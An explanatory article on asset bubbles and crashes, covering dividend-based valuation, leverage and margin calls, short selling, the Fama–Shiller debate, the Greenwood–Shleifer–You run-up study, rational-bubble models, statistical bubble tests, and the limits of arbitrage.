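# Asset bubbles, credit booms and the timing of crashes: the 2008 crisis and the case of AI companies

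## Prices, debt and bets against a price

An asset bubble occurs when an asset's price stays well above the value of the cash it should pay its owner because buyers expect to sell it to someone else for more. The usual examples are Dutch tulip bulbs in the 1630s, the South Sea Company in 1720 and internet shares in the late 1990s. Shares in the South Sea Company and in its French counterpart, the Mississippi Company, rose about tenfold within months and then lost 70% to 90% of their peak value, according to *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), a review from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

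Some asset bubbles do lasting damage to people who never owned the asset. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger described in 1978 how this usually happens. Banks that bought the asset, or lent to its buyers, take losses when the price falls, and then cut the credit that everyone else relies on. The 2008 financial crisis is the main modern case, and the share prices of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have renewed interest in the subject.

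### What an asset is worth

A share is worth the present value of all its future dividends, in the textbook statement of OpenStax's *Dividend Discount Models (DDMs)*. Present value allows for the wait and the risk. If investors require a return of 8% a year, a payment of 108 due next year is worth 100 today. Call that required return r, the discount rate. If next year's dividend is D, and dividends then grow at a constant rate g for ever, the share is worth

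D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

As long as g is smaller than r, this endless sum comes to something very short:

P = D/(r − g)

This is the share's fundamental value. The same reasoning covers a house, with rent in place of dividends, or a whole stock market.

A small change in expected growth can change the price a lot, because growth is subtracted from r in the denominator. If D = 1 and r = 8%, the share is worth 1/0.04, or 25, if dividends will grow at 4% a year, and 1/0.02, or 50, if they will grow at 6%. It takes years to learn which forecast was right. After five years of growth, the dividend in the optimist's forecast is only about 10% larger than in the pessimist's. Dividends more than ten years away make up 69% of the price of 25 and 83% of the price of 50. Two careful people can therefore disagree honestly about a company's growth and each conclude that the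 other's price is absurd.

Whole markets show the same sensitivity. In *Why Does the Stock Market Fluctuate?*, Barsky and De Long (1992) pointed out that r − g is so small for US shares that revising g by about one percentage point changes r − g by roughly a quarter. They then calculated what investors would have paid for the US market between 1880 and 1991 if they had projected past dividend growth into the future, and the result closely tracked the long swings in actual prices. Investors could have been learning sensibly about an economy whose growth rate nobody knew, or they could equally have been extrapolating naively. Barsky and De Long were not sure that any test could distinguish between these explanations.

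Uncertainty about growth also raises the value of a share. Suppose g is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. The average is still 4%, but the share is worth 16.7 in one case and 50 in the other. The average of those values is 33, compared with 25 if g is certain to be 4%. Pastor and Veronesi (2004) used this effect in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* to argue that technology shares were not necessarily overpriced at their peak in March 2000. In their illustration, a share sells for 50 times its dividend and investors require a return of 20% a year. If g is known, it has to be 18% to justify the price, but if g is uniformly distributed with a standard deviation of four percentage points, an average of 13.06% is enough.

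The illustration slightly overstates the effect. The top of that band comes within about two hundredths of a percentage point of the 20% discount rate, where the formula's result approaches infinity, and those extreme cases account for much of the effect. Pastor and Veronesi base their actual argument on a fuller model, partly because many technology companies paid no dividends. But the direction of the effect is right, and it is strongest for young companies in new industries, where a very high price is also most likely to be called a bubble.

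The forecast is no easier for other assets. *Why Bubbles Occur* gives the example of a house, whose fundamental value depends on what tenants will pay to live in that spot in 20, 50 or 100 years. That value is simple to define, but nobody can look it up.

### Overpriced is not the same as about to fall

Economists do not use "bubble" consistently. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025), a survey of the definitions, found many different ones, along with repeated claims that most economists agree on one. Kindleberger meant a rapid and unsustainable price rise that ends in collapse. Theorists usually mean a price above fundamental value, whether or not it later collapses. Brunnermeier (2008), in *Bubbles*, adds that people pay such a price because they believe they can resell for more. The theorists' definition is more useful for questions of timing, because nobody can see the whole of Kindleberger's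 pattern until the price has collapsed.

A run-up is a large, fast rise in price, which may be fully justified. A correction is a fall that brings a price back towards fundamental value at any speed, even over ten years. A crash is a large fall in a short time. Researchers set different thresholds for "large" and "short". In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) looked for US industries whose shares had returned at least 100% in two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market, and counted a crash when prices fell 40% within a two-year period. Health-sector shares met the run-up threshold in April 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year, on average, for the next three years.

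An asset can also be worth holding even when every buyer knows it is overpriced. Its price then has two parts, its fundamental value and a bubble on top. The bubble pays no dividends, so a buyer who requires 8% a year will pay for it only if it grows by 8% a year on average. Brunnermeier sets out a version of this idea by the economists Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson, in which the bubble has some chance of bursting and vanishing in every period. If that chance is 10% a year, the bubble has to grow by 20% in each year that it survives, because 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08. It then has a 59% chance of lasting five years, by which time it would be about two and a half times its original size.

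Models of this type require a bubble that could in principle last for ever, which *Why Bubbles Occur* treats as a serious weakness. But they do show why "this is too expensive" and "this will fall soon" are separate claims that need separate evidence. For example, Robert Shiller, an economist well known for his work on overpriced markets, drew attention to the high level of US share prices in December 1996. Greenwood and colleagues recount that prices then doubled, and fell only much later.

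### Debt and leverage

Leverage is the ratio of the value of someone's assets to the amount of their own money invested in them, with the rest borrowed. An investor who puts in 10 and borrows 90 to buy assets worth 100 has leverage of 10 to 1. If the assets fall by 10%, to 90, they are worth only what the investor owes, and the investor's own 10 is gone. At 30 to 1, the investor has put in only 3.33 of every 100, so a fall of about 3.3% wipes it out. Leverage attracts investors because it increases gains in the same proportion. At 30 to 1, a 1% rise earns 30% on the investor's own money, before interest.

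| Leverage | Owner's money per 100 of assets | Return to the owner if assets rise 1% | Fall that wipes the owner out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 50 | 2% | 50% |
| 10 to 1 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 30 to 1 | 3.33 | 30% | 3.3% |

Leverage also rises when prices fall, even if the investor borrows nothing more. If an investor has 100 of assets and 90 of debt, leverage is 10 to 1. After a 5% fall in price, the investor has 95 of assets, 90 of debt and 5 of their own money, so leverage is 19 to 1. To get back to 10 to 1, the investor must sell 45 of assets and use the proceeds to repay debt. A 5% fall in price can therefore lead the investor to sell nearly half the portfolio, even if they haven't changed their mind about what the assets are worth.

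When prices fall, lenders often force investors who bought with borrowed money to sell. People who borrow from a broker to buy shares do so in a margin account, where the shares secure the loan and the customer's own stake is the margin. US rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, require a margin of 50% at purchase for most shares, which limits leverage to 2 to 1 at the start. In an example from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a buyer borrows half the price of a $50 share. If the share falls to $15, the buyer loses the whole $25 stake and still owes $10 plus interest. The broker would normally make a margin call, a demand for more cash or securities, well before that point, but the SEC's *Understanding Margin Accounts* warns that the broker may sell customers' securities without telling them first.

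Banks and large funds borrow on much smaller margins, often through repurchase agreements (repo). The borrower sells a security for cash and agrees to buy it back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The difference is the interest. The lender provides less cash than the security is worth, and *Extending the Black-Scholes Option Pricing Theory* (2015) gives the loan against a share priced at S as (1 − h)S, where h is the "haircut". A 5% haircut allows leverage of up to 20 to 1, and a 10% haircut allows up to 10 to 1. A nervous lender can raise the haircut or refuse to renew the loan.

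Securitisation moves debt from the lender to investors. A bank pools many loans, such as mortgages, and sells claims on the borrowers' payments. These claims are often ranked so that some investors are paid before others. The bank gets cash that it can lend again, and the risk of default passes largely to the investors, who may include other banks.

Debt is not necessary for a crash. *Why Bubbles Occur* notes that investors did not borrow heavily against technology shares in the late 1990s, yet those shares still collapsed. Debt forces some owners to sell at a particular moment and makes lenders share the loss.

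### Betting against a price

If an asset's price is too high, an investor should be able to profit by betting against it. The standard way is to take a short position, which means borrowing the asset, selling it, and buying it back later to return to the lender. In the example from the SEC's *An Introduction to Short Sales*, an investor borrows a share and sells it at $60. If the price falls to $40, the investor buys it back and keeps $20, less costs. If it rises to $80, the investor loses $20. An ordinary buyer can lose no more than the purchase price, but a short seller's potential loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising.

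Waiting also costs money, because the short seller pays a fee to borrow the shares and owes the lender any dividends. The fee is small for many shares but very high for a few. *The incredible cost of short selling*, by the asset manager Acadian, cites research in which the proportion of US shares costing more than 1% a year to borrow rose from under 10% in 2001 to about 50% in 2023. That figure counts small and large companies equally, so it is a poor guide to the cost of betting against the largest ones. At a fee of 10% a year, a short position of 100 costs 30 in fees if the price stays flat for three years, whether or not it later falls.

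Short sellers also face margin calls, because a losing short position grows as the capital behind it shrinks, whereas a losing bet on a rising price gets smaller. Suppose an investor with 100 of capital sells 100 of shares short, convinced that they are worth 50. If the price rises by 30%, the investor loses 30 and has 70 of capital left, while the shares now cost 130 to buy back.

Whether the broker demands more capital at this point depends on its terms. FINRA's *Interpretations of Rule 4210* (2024), from the body that oversees US brokers, requires that for shares priced at $5 or more, the customer's capital be at least 30% of the value of the short position. Here the investor has 70 against 130, or 54%, and would stay above the minimum until the price was about 54% higher than when the investor sold. An investor who had put up only the 50 that federal rules require at the start would have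 to add capital after a rise of about 15%. Brokers may also set a higher minimum, and one that required 60% would already have demanded more capital.

If the investor cannot find more cash and has to buy the shares back at 130, only 70 of the original 100 is left, even if the price later falls to 50 as predicted. An investor with enough cash to hold on would end with 150, before fees. One who cut the position from 130 to 70, to match the remaining capital, would end with about 113.

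A short seller can also be forced to close a position when the price has not moved, because the owner of the borrowed shares may ask for them back at any time. In *Short Selling with Margin Risk and Recall Risk*, Glover and Hulley (2019) modelled this risk alongside the risk of margin calls and found that together they substantially reduce the value of a short position. An investor who anticipates these risks has good reason to bet less or to wait.

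Investors usually bet against debt with a different instrument, the credit default swap. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if a named debt defaults. A buyer who does not own the debt is betting on default. That buyer can lose no more than the premiums, but must keep paying them as long as the borrower does not default.

All these bets therefore depend on when the price falls as well as on what the asset is worth, and the timing is usually harder to judge. The study of crashes has the same two parts. One is what builds up beforehand: how far prices have moved from fundamental value, how much debt supports them, and who holds that debt. The other is why the crash comes when it does, often years after well-informed people have pointed out the build-up.

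## Can a bubble be recognised before it bursts, and how long does it last?

Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, has long argued that nobody knows how to identify a bubble in advance. He is best known for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect all available information, and shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Robert Shiller, whose view of markets is close to the opposite. In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing*, Fama (2013) counted a steep price rise as a bubble only if it was irrational and people could predict from it that the price would fall steeply. By this definition, if nobody can say beforehand that a price will fall, "bubble" is only a name people give to a rise after it has reversed.

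In a 2016 discussion for Chicago Booth Review, Fama asked for a systematic method of predicting when a price rise will end, and said that every statistical attempt had failed. He attributed the apparent successes to selection. In *What's a Bubble* (2013), a report by the radio station WNIN, he complained that after each crash the media find somebody who predicted it, and "that person gets anointed" without anyone checking their other predictions. The complaint is fair, because if 1,000 commentators guess at random whether prices will rise or fall in each of three years, about 125 will be right every time. Fama said he would be convinced if Shiller could predict the next ten bubbles, which Shiller thought he could probably do if he lived long enough.

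Shiller's *Speculative Asset Prices* defines a bubble differently, as a situation in which news of rising prices excites investors and the excitement spreads from person to person. An observer could in principle apply this definition while prices are still rising, because it does not depend on what they do later. But the observer would have to measure investors' enthusiasm, which may be justified.

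### Why a test of the price is also a test of the model

To show that a price is too high, a researcher has to compare it with fundamental value, which nobody observes directly. The researcher therefore needs a model to estimate that value, and a gap between the estimate and the price may mean that the model is wrong. Cochrane (2013) credits Fama with proving that any test of market efficiency also tests the assumed model of how the market sets prices. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem.

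Under the dividend formula from the previous section, for example, a share with a dividend of 1, growth of 4% and a required return of 8% is worth 25. If investors become less worried about risk and accept 7%, it is worth 33.3. A researcher who still assumes 8% will conclude that the share is overpriced by a third. If investors later become nervous and require 8% again, the price will fall by 25%, and the researcher will seem to have been right.

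Cochrane notes that high prices relative to earnings, dividends or rents have preceded low returns in shares, bonds, currencies and property. This part of Shiller's case is not in dispute, but two explanations fit the data. One is that buyers overpaid. The other, Fama's, is that investors dislike risk less in good times than in bad, so in good times they knowingly accept a lower return.

A forecast of negative returns would be harder for Fama to explain, since few people would hold risky shares if they expected to lose money. He said in his lecture that there was no reliable evidence of such forecasts. Engsted (2014) replied in *Fama on bubbles* that Shiller had published one in January 2000, when the market's price relative to its earnings implied substantially negative returns over the next ten years. Shiller's forecast was good, since US shares did lose value after inflation over that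 decade, but it was a single forecast about one market.

Richard Thaler, the behavioural economist who debated Fama in 2016, prefers to look at the few assets whose fundamental value is easy to observe. One example is a closed-end fund, which owns other companies' shares that have a known market value. A fund with the ticker CUBA owned nothing in Cuba, and its shares usually sold for 10% to 15% less than its holdings were worth. When President Obama announced that he would relax relations with Cuba, the fund's share price jumped to 70% above the value of its holdings, and by Thaler's account it took about a year to come back down. Fama called this an anecdote. It shows that a price can be badly wrong even when there is no doubt about how to value the asset, but it is weak evidence about the whole stock market or housing, and Thaler conceded that he had only a suspicion about housing.

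### What followed 40 industry run-ups

Greenwood, Shleifer and You wrote *Bubbles for Fama* to answer Fama's challenge on his own terms. Their rule picked out possible bubbles using only what investors knew at the time, and they applied it to 48 US industries from January 1926 to March 2014. Besides the two-year doubling described in the previous section, an industry had to have returned at least 50% over five years, which excluded shares that were merely recovering from a slump. They recorded the first month in which an industry qualified, then ignored any further signal from it for two years. A 40% fall from any high point in those two years counted as a crash.

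Of the 40 run-ups that met the rule, 21 ended in a crash within two years. In an ordinary two-year period, an industry had a 14% chance of crashing. The risk rose steeply with the size of the run-up. It also rose with size, but less steeply, in a second sample of broader sectors in other countries from 1987 to 2012.

| Minimum two-year return, absolute and relative to the market | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Run-ups in other countries | Share that crashed |
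|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

The rows overlap because an industry that gained 150% had usually passed the lower thresholds first. The 80% in the last row is 12 of the 15 industries.

Fama was nevertheless right about average returns. Across the 40 US run-ups, the industry's shares returned 7% in the next year and 0% over two years, which was no worse than the market. But the industries that crashed had lost 42% after two years, while the others had gained 46%. An investor who sold every industry that had doubled would have avoided 21 crashes and missed 19 large gains, with little net effect on returns. Only run-ups of 125% or more preceded returns clearly below the market's, and Greenwood and colleagues describe even that result as statistically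 marginal because there were so few cases.

The crashes also took time to arrive. In the 21 industries that did crash, prices peaked an average of six months after the signal, after rising another 30%. Precious-metal shares rose another 108% in the nine months after their signal in December 1979. In nine of the 21 industries, the crash began within three months of the signal, and shares lost an average of 41% in the first year. In the other twelve, shares were up an average of 22% after a year, so an investor who had shorted them at the signal would have been losing money even though all twelve eventually crashed. After two years the gap was much smaller, with average losses of 49% in the first group and 37% in the second.

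Greenwood and colleagues then asked whether anything besides price could separate the run-ups that crashed from those that did not. Several features could:

- Volatility, the size of day-to-day price movements, had risen over the previous year relative to other shares in the industries that crashed, and had fallen slightly in the rest.
- About 34% of firms had issued a substantial number of new shares in the past year, compared with 22% where no crash followed.
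- Younger firms had risen faster than older ones.
- The whole US market was more expensive, at about 25 times its average earnings over ten years, compared with 19 times.
- The price rise had accelerated. The second year contributed 123 percentage points of the two-year return, compared with 91 where no crash followed, although part of that difference arises simply because the run-ups that crashed were larger.

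In the US sample, turnover, the proportion of shares that change hands, was unusually high during run-ups, and equally so whether or not a crash followed. This weakens the common idea that frantic trading is a sign of a bubble. Sales growth did not help identify the run-ups that would crash either, because nearly all of these industries were growing fast.

With eleven features and only 40 cases, some features will seem to predict crashes by luck. Under the strictest correction for this that Greenwood and colleagues discuss, a difference must be about 3.01 times its standard error to count as significant. Acceleration, which best separated US crashes from the other run-ups, narrowly missed at 2.99. Under a less strict correction, five features still predicted later returns. The sample from other countries, with 53 crashes in 107 run-ups, gave similar results, and high volatility was the clearest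 warning there. That sample is a useful check, but many of its run-ups belonged to the same worldwide booms in technology or commodities, so they are not fully independent cases.

According to Greenwood and colleagues' own presentation of the results, it was nearly impossible to beat the market over one year by selling after a run-up. Investors could do it over two years if they combined the price rise with rising volatility, heavy share issuance or the age of the firms. But that result relies partly on hindsight, because the level at which the investor sold was based on the average of the run-ups that had crashed, which nobody could have calculated until the end of the sample.

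### Overpriced, or only turbulent?

Matthew Richardson, in *Discussion of "Bubbles for Fama"*, accepted that crashes are more common after a large rise, but pointed out that they are also more common after a large fall, when nobody would call the industry a bubble. He argues that large price moves in either direction are a sign that an industry has become volatile, and volatile industries go on to have more large moves.

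He also doubted that a 40% fall is unusual enough to count as a crash. If a price moves at random with no upward trend and annual volatility σ, its largest expected fall from a high over T years is approximately

σ × √(πT/2)

Using the median industry's volatility of 26%, Richardson estimated the typical fall at around 40% over two years, or 33% if prices also trend upwards at a normal rate. This part of the argument is less convincing, because if falls of that size were typical, far more than 14% of ordinary two-year periods would contain a crash.

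Greenwood and colleagues partly address whether volatility explains the crashes. Among industries with equal past volatility, those whose stocks had doubled were still much more likely to crash. They found no matching increase in further large gains. After a run-up of 100%, only 18% of US industries went on to earn 40% more than a safe investment over two years. The comparison is slightly uneven, however, because a crash counted if it happened at any point during the two years, while a gain counted only if it remained at the end.

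More data have since strengthened Richardson's side. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, extended the industry study to 2024 and repeated it on US industries from 1871 to 1938. In both periods, prices were flat on average after a large run-up, as Greenwood and colleagues had found. But after an industry's prices had doubled within a year, both a crash and another large gain were more likely. In the modern data, absolute returns after such a doubling were clearly poor, but the difference in average returns disappeared once they subtracted the market's return. This suggests that industries tend to soar when the whole market is expensive and then fall with it.

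Richardson's remaining point, about sample size, has no good answer. Industries move together, as when automobiles, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities all gave signals in 1928 or 1929, and several technology industries did in 1999 and 2000. He estimated that the 40 run-ups contain about as much information as 20 independent ones, so the list of warning features rests on the equivalent of comparing ten crashes with ten non-crashes. A doubling in two years is good evidence that the risk of a crash has risen well above normal, but there is much weaker evidence that anyone can tell which industries will crash.

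Whole markets have crashed less often after doubling than industries have. Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, collected annual returns for 41 national stock markets, most of them measured in dollars, and included markets that war or revolution had closed. He found 72 cases in which a market at least doubled in a calendar year. In the following year, only three halved (Austria after 1923, Argentina after 1976 and Poland after 1993), while six doubled again. Five years after the doubling, 11 were below half their level at the end of it, and 19 had doubled again. The chance of being down by half after five years was therefore about 15%, compared with 6% for markets in general. For markets that had taken up to three years to double, it was about 10%.

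The studies measure different things, so these far more reassuring numbers can't be compared directly with one crash in every two run-ups. A national market spreads its risk over many industries. Goetzmann also counted only falls of at least 50%, instead of 40%, and compared prices only at the end of the first and fifth years, so his count leaves out a market that halved and then recovered within five years. An investor with no debt might reasonably ignore such a fall, but it would have wiped out one with leverage of 2 to 1.

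### When the technology is new

Many run-ups begin with a real invention, and nobody knows at the start how much it will earn. Pastor and Veronesi argued that technology shares were priced so high in 2000 because uncertainty about growth itself raises the value of a share. On its own, this explains a high price but not a crash. Their later paper, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), offers an explanation for both that does not require anyone to be irrational.

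In their model, a new technology begins on a small scale. If it fails, only a small part of the economy suffers, so investors can spread the risk and do not require much extra return. Good news then makes the shares soar. As the technology succeeds, the rest of the economy starts to adopt it, and investors can no longer escape the risk by owning something else. They therefore require a higher return, which pushes the price down even though the technology is doing well. In the dividend formula, a rise in the required return from 8% to 10%, with growth still at 4%, cuts the price from 25 to 16.7.

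In hindsight, prices can be seen to rise and collapse around each technology that changed the economy. Investors could not have profited from this pattern because they did not know at the time that the technology would win. According to Goetzmann and colleagues, the model predicts bubbles in technologies with high uncertainty and fast adoption. Pastor and Veronesi tested this prediction on the American railway boom of the 19th century.

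Other historical work suggests that investors in past run-ups were selective, at least to some extent, about which innovations they backed. Goetzmann cites research on the 1920s which found that shares in US firms whose patents later proved valuable had risen more than others before the crash. His own work with colleagues on 1720 linked share prices to Atlantic trade and to new kinds of maritime insurance. These findings are stronger evidence against collective madness than against overpricing, because investors can identify the right inventions and still pay too much for them.

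The argument also makes the warning features harder to interpret. Rising volatility and large gains among young firms preceded crashes in the study by Greenwood and colleagues, but an uncertain new industry would show both, whether or not its shares were overpriced. Its firms would also have good reason to issue shares, because they need money to build. The two accounts differ on returns, however. If prices are rational, investors should not be able to predict from a combination of public facts that an industry's shares are about to do badly. Greenwood and colleagues found that such a combination did predict poor returns, but their sample was too small to settle the matter.

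### A bubble without a timetable

Fama's test has another weakness, which is that some bubbles would fail it even though they are certain to burst. The model by Blanchard and Watson, which the previous section introduced, makes this exact. Suppose a bubble of size B survives the year with probability p and otherwise disappears completely. A buyer who requires a return of r will hold it only if its expected size next year is (1 + r)B. Since a burst bubble is worth nothing,

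p × (size if it survives) = (1 + r)B

and so a surviving bubble has to grow by a factor of (1 + r)/p each year.

If p is 0.8 and r is 5%, the bubble grows by a factor of 1.05/0.8 = 1.3125, or 31% a year, while it lasts. Its average life is 1/(1 − p), or five years, counting the year in which it bursts. The chance that it bursts within the first three years is 49%. Its chance of surviving five full years is 0.8⁵, about 33%, and if it does, it will be nearly four times its original size.

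A bubble of this kind does not become more likely to burst as it ages. After five years, its expected remaining life is still five years, the same as on the first day. Someone who knows all about the bubble cannot make an easy profit from it either, because an 80% chance of gaining 31% and a 20% chance of losing everything average out to a return of 5%, which is what the buyer required. Engsted therefore argues that Fama's main evidence, the lack of predictable price declines, cannot rule out such bubbles. He also notes that Fama seems never to have discussed rational bubbles in public, though he has written about irrational ones for decades.

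The constant probability is only a simplifying assumption. According to *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation* (1995), a survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, Blanchard and Watson suggested that a bubble's chance of survival might depend on its age, its distance from fundamental value or economic news. If old or very large bubbles are more likely to burst, an observer could say something about when a bubble might burst.

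In this theory, a bubble can never be negative, cannot restart once it has burst completely, and cannot form in an asset whose price has a ceiling, such as a bond that will repay a fixed sum. Greenwood and colleagues add that recent evidence counts against rational bubbles of this type. The model is more useful for showing the problem an investor would face than for describing any actual market.

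### Statistical alarms

A surviving bubble grows faster than the rest of the price, so the whole price should eventually accelerate. For example, if a fundamental value of 100 grows by 2% a year and a bubble of 10 grows by 31%, the total price rises by 4.7% in the first year. It rises by 9.6% in the sixth year if the bubble lasts that long.

Tests for explosive prices look for this acceleration. They usually start from the ratio of price to dividends, so that ordinary growth in dividends does not trigger an alarm, and estimate an equation of the form

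ratio this month = a + ρ × (ratio last month) + error

The ratio tends to return to a normal level if ρ is below 1, but each departure from normal leads to a larger one if ρ is above 1. The economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed the best-known version of this test. It repeats the estimate over many periods with different start and end dates, so it can date the beginning and end of a bubble and find a second one after an earlier one has collapsed.

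Engsted ran a simpler test on the US market from 1881 to April 2000 and estimated ρ at 1.008, with a standard error of 0.003, which means that departures from normal were growing by about 0.8% a month, or 10% a year. He also found an explosive result when the sample ended on any date from July 1997 to May 2002. An investor using the test would therefore have seen signs of a bubble from almost three years before the peak until two years after it.

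The method also produces false alarms. A test that wrongly signals a bubble 5% of the time will, on average, flag one in 20 markets that have no bubble. Engsted argues that the dividends of a whole market are unlikely to grow explosively, but accepts that those of some internet companies might have been expected to. A ratio that falls faster and faster can also look explosive. When Phillips, Shi and Yu applied their test to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, it signalled a bubble during the collapse of late 2008 as well as during earlier booms.

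The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues went further and tried to estimate the date of the crash. In their log-periodic model, the logarithm of the price follows

ln p(t) = A − B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)

where t_c is the most likely time of the crash and m lies between 0 and 1. The B term makes the price rise faster and faster as t_c approaches. The cosine adds swings that shorten by a constant ratio, so that successive peaks might come 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before t_c. The researcher fits the curve to past prices and reads off the date.

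The curve has seven adjustable numbers, enough to fit many price series that never crash, and the estimated date often changes as each new month of prices is added. The model also allows a bubble to end without a crash, so a date that passes without one does not refute it. Fama's objection about selection applies here, because a few successful dates mean little without a complete record of the dates researchers published in advance, including the misses.

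### How long the famous episodes lasted

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave the best-known early warning in *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*, a dinner speech on 5 December 1996. He asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values", and mentioned Japan as a country where a long contraction had followed, but he made no forecast. According to the R Street Institute's *Alan Greenspan's 'irrational exuberance,' then and now*, Robert Rubin, then Treasury secretary, had already told Greenspan not to comment publicly on share prices because people would realise that he knew no more than anyone else.

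US shares had risen by more than 64% in the two years before Alan Greenspan's "irrational exuberance" speech of December 1996. In *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18*, Elfenbein (2014) recalls that the S&P 500 lost 0.64% the next day, and that the whole market, with dividends included, then returned another 114% before it peaked in March 2000. Someone who bought on the day of the speech and held through two crashes would have earned about 8% a year by December 2014. Fama said in 2016 that the market had never gone back to its level of December 1996. That is true if dividends are included, but on price alone the S&P 500 briefly fell below that level in March 2009, more than twelve years after the speech.

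The table compares this episode with four other famous ones. The figures for the rise are approximate except for internet shares, and they cover whole markets, so they understate how much the most fashionable assets rose.

| Episode | A prominent early warning | Peak | Delay | Rise between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railway shares | Newspaper articles during 1845 | August 1845 | Months | Depends on the article |
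| US shares, 1920s | Paul Warburg, banker, March 1929 | September 1929 | 6 months | About 20% |
| Japanese shares, 1980s | George Soros, investor, autumn 1987 | December 1989 | Over 2 years | About 50% |
| US shares, internet boom | Alan Greenspan, December 1996 | March 2000 | 3 years 3 months | 114% |
| US houses | Dean Baker, economist, August 2002 | 2006 | About 4 years | About 45% |

The Blanchard and Watson model predicts delays as varied as these. If every bubble had a one-in-five chance of bursting each year, 20% would burst within a year and 41% would last more than four years. Five cases are too few to show whether bubbles have a typical lifespan.

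The delay also depends heavily on which warning one chooses. In the internet boom, Greenspan's speech came 39 months before the peak, and Engsted's test would have given an alarm about 33 months before it. The rule that Greenwood and colleagues used, a doubling in two years, picked out German technology shares in March 1998, 23 months before their peak, and they more than doubled again. In the US, the same rule picked out computer hardware in March 1999, 17 months before its peak, and prices rose a further 113%. It picked out electronic equipment only in December 1999, three months before the peak, and prices rose another 31%. Counting from 1996 rather than 1999 therefore makes early warnings look less useful.

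If someone warns every year, a later writer can pick whichever warning came at a convenient distance from the peak. Even a single warning, such as Soros's, is hard to judge. Japanese shares fell sharply within weeks of it, in the worldwide crash of October 1987, but had regained their old high by the following spring. Whether he was right immediately, wrong, or two years early depends on how long a period after the warning is considered.

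The choice of episodes introduces a larger bias, because every row in the table ends in a crash. US software shares met the doubling rule in August 1978 and returned another 128% over the next two years. A warning then would have looked wrong, and tables of early warnings leave such cases out. Goetzmann and colleagues found 394 months since 1792 in which the US market had risen by at least 50% over three years. Of these, 144 preceded another gain of at least 50% within five years, and only 50 preceded a fall that wiped out the earlier gain. The three-year periods overlap heavily, so these are a few episodes counted many times. When the market had doubled over three years, seven months preceded another doubling and ten preceded a full reversal, but so few months could come from just one or two episodes.

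A fixed cut-off creates the opposite bias. Greenwood and colleagues allowed two years for a crash, so they could not credit a warning in 1996 with predicting a crash in 2000. But they also counted an industry as a survivor if its crash began in the third year. No cut-off is long enough for every case. Goetzmann describes shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese financial institution, which doubled in price in 1602 while the income they paid fell from 3% of the price to 1.5%. The price did not fall back to its earlier level until 1683. An investor who sold in 1603 because the shares were too expensive would have missed a 20-year boom.

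## Why informed investors do not end a bubble at once

If a share is worth 50 and sells for 100, investors who know this can profit by selling it if they own it, or selling it short if they don't. They keep selling until the price falls to 50. Fama wrote in 1965 that sophisticated traders might in this way cause bubbles "to burst before they really get under way" (quoted in Brunnermeier's lectures).

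The argument also applies to informed investors who would rather sell later. If they all expect the price to drop to 50 in December, none of them will want to hold the share at the end of November, so the price will drop in November instead. But then nobody will want to hold it at the end of October, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the day the share first became overpriced.

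Economists call an informed investor who trades against a wrong price an arbitrageur. The argument assumes that arbitrageurs have enough money to outweigh everyone else, can wait as long as it takes, and can sell short at little cost. The step from December back to October also assumes that each of them knows what the others know. Economists have dropped these assumptions one by one, and a bubble can survive if any one of them fails.

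### Too little money, and most of it other people's

Hedge funds come closest to the arbitrageurs in the theory. These private funds for institutions and wealthy clients can borrow and sell short more freely than ordinary funds. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) cites estimates that they managed between $150 billion and $200 billion in total in early 2000. The shares on Nasdaq, the exchange where most US technology companies were listed, had been worth more than $5 trillion in 1999. A fund that shorted technology shares also could not protect itself by buying similar assets at a fair price, because there were none. It would therefore lose money if the industry's prospects really did improve.

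Most of a hedge fund's money belongs to clients, who can withdraw it. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, focuses on this problem. As *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) summarizes it, a fund manager passes up a profitable long-term bet because the price may first move further from fundamental value. If it did, she would have to report a loss, her clients would withdraw money, and she would have to close the position at the worst time.

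Suppose a fund has $100 million of clients' money and shorts $50 million of shares that trade at $100 each but are worth $50. The price then rises to $140. Each share is now overpriced by $90 instead of $50, so the bet is more attractive. But the fund has lost $20 million, and a client who cannot value the shares sees only that the manager has lost a fifth of the money. If a quarter of the clients leave, the manager has to buy back about a quarter of the shares she shorted, at $140, and her buying pushes the price up a little more. If all of them leave, the fund closes with a 20% loss even though she was right about what the shares were worth. A manager who foresees this will make a smaller bet at the start.

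Clients do behave roughly like this. Brunnermeier and Nagel cite research showing that investors withdraw money from both mutual funds and hedge funds after poor results, even though many hedge funds make clients wait before withdrawing.

Even a short seller without clients may have trouble waiting. In 1990 Bradford De Long, Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann published a model in which some investors, whom they called noise traders, buy and sell on moods unrelated to value. These moods may become more extreme before they fade, a danger economists call noise-trader risk. Suppose a share is worth 100 but sells for 110, and a short seller has to close her position within a year. The price has a 60% chance of returning to 100, which would earn her 10, and a 40% chance of rising to 125, which would lose her 15. Her average profit is zero, although she is certain what the share is worth.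 With slightly better odds she would bet, but only a small amount if she dislikes risk.

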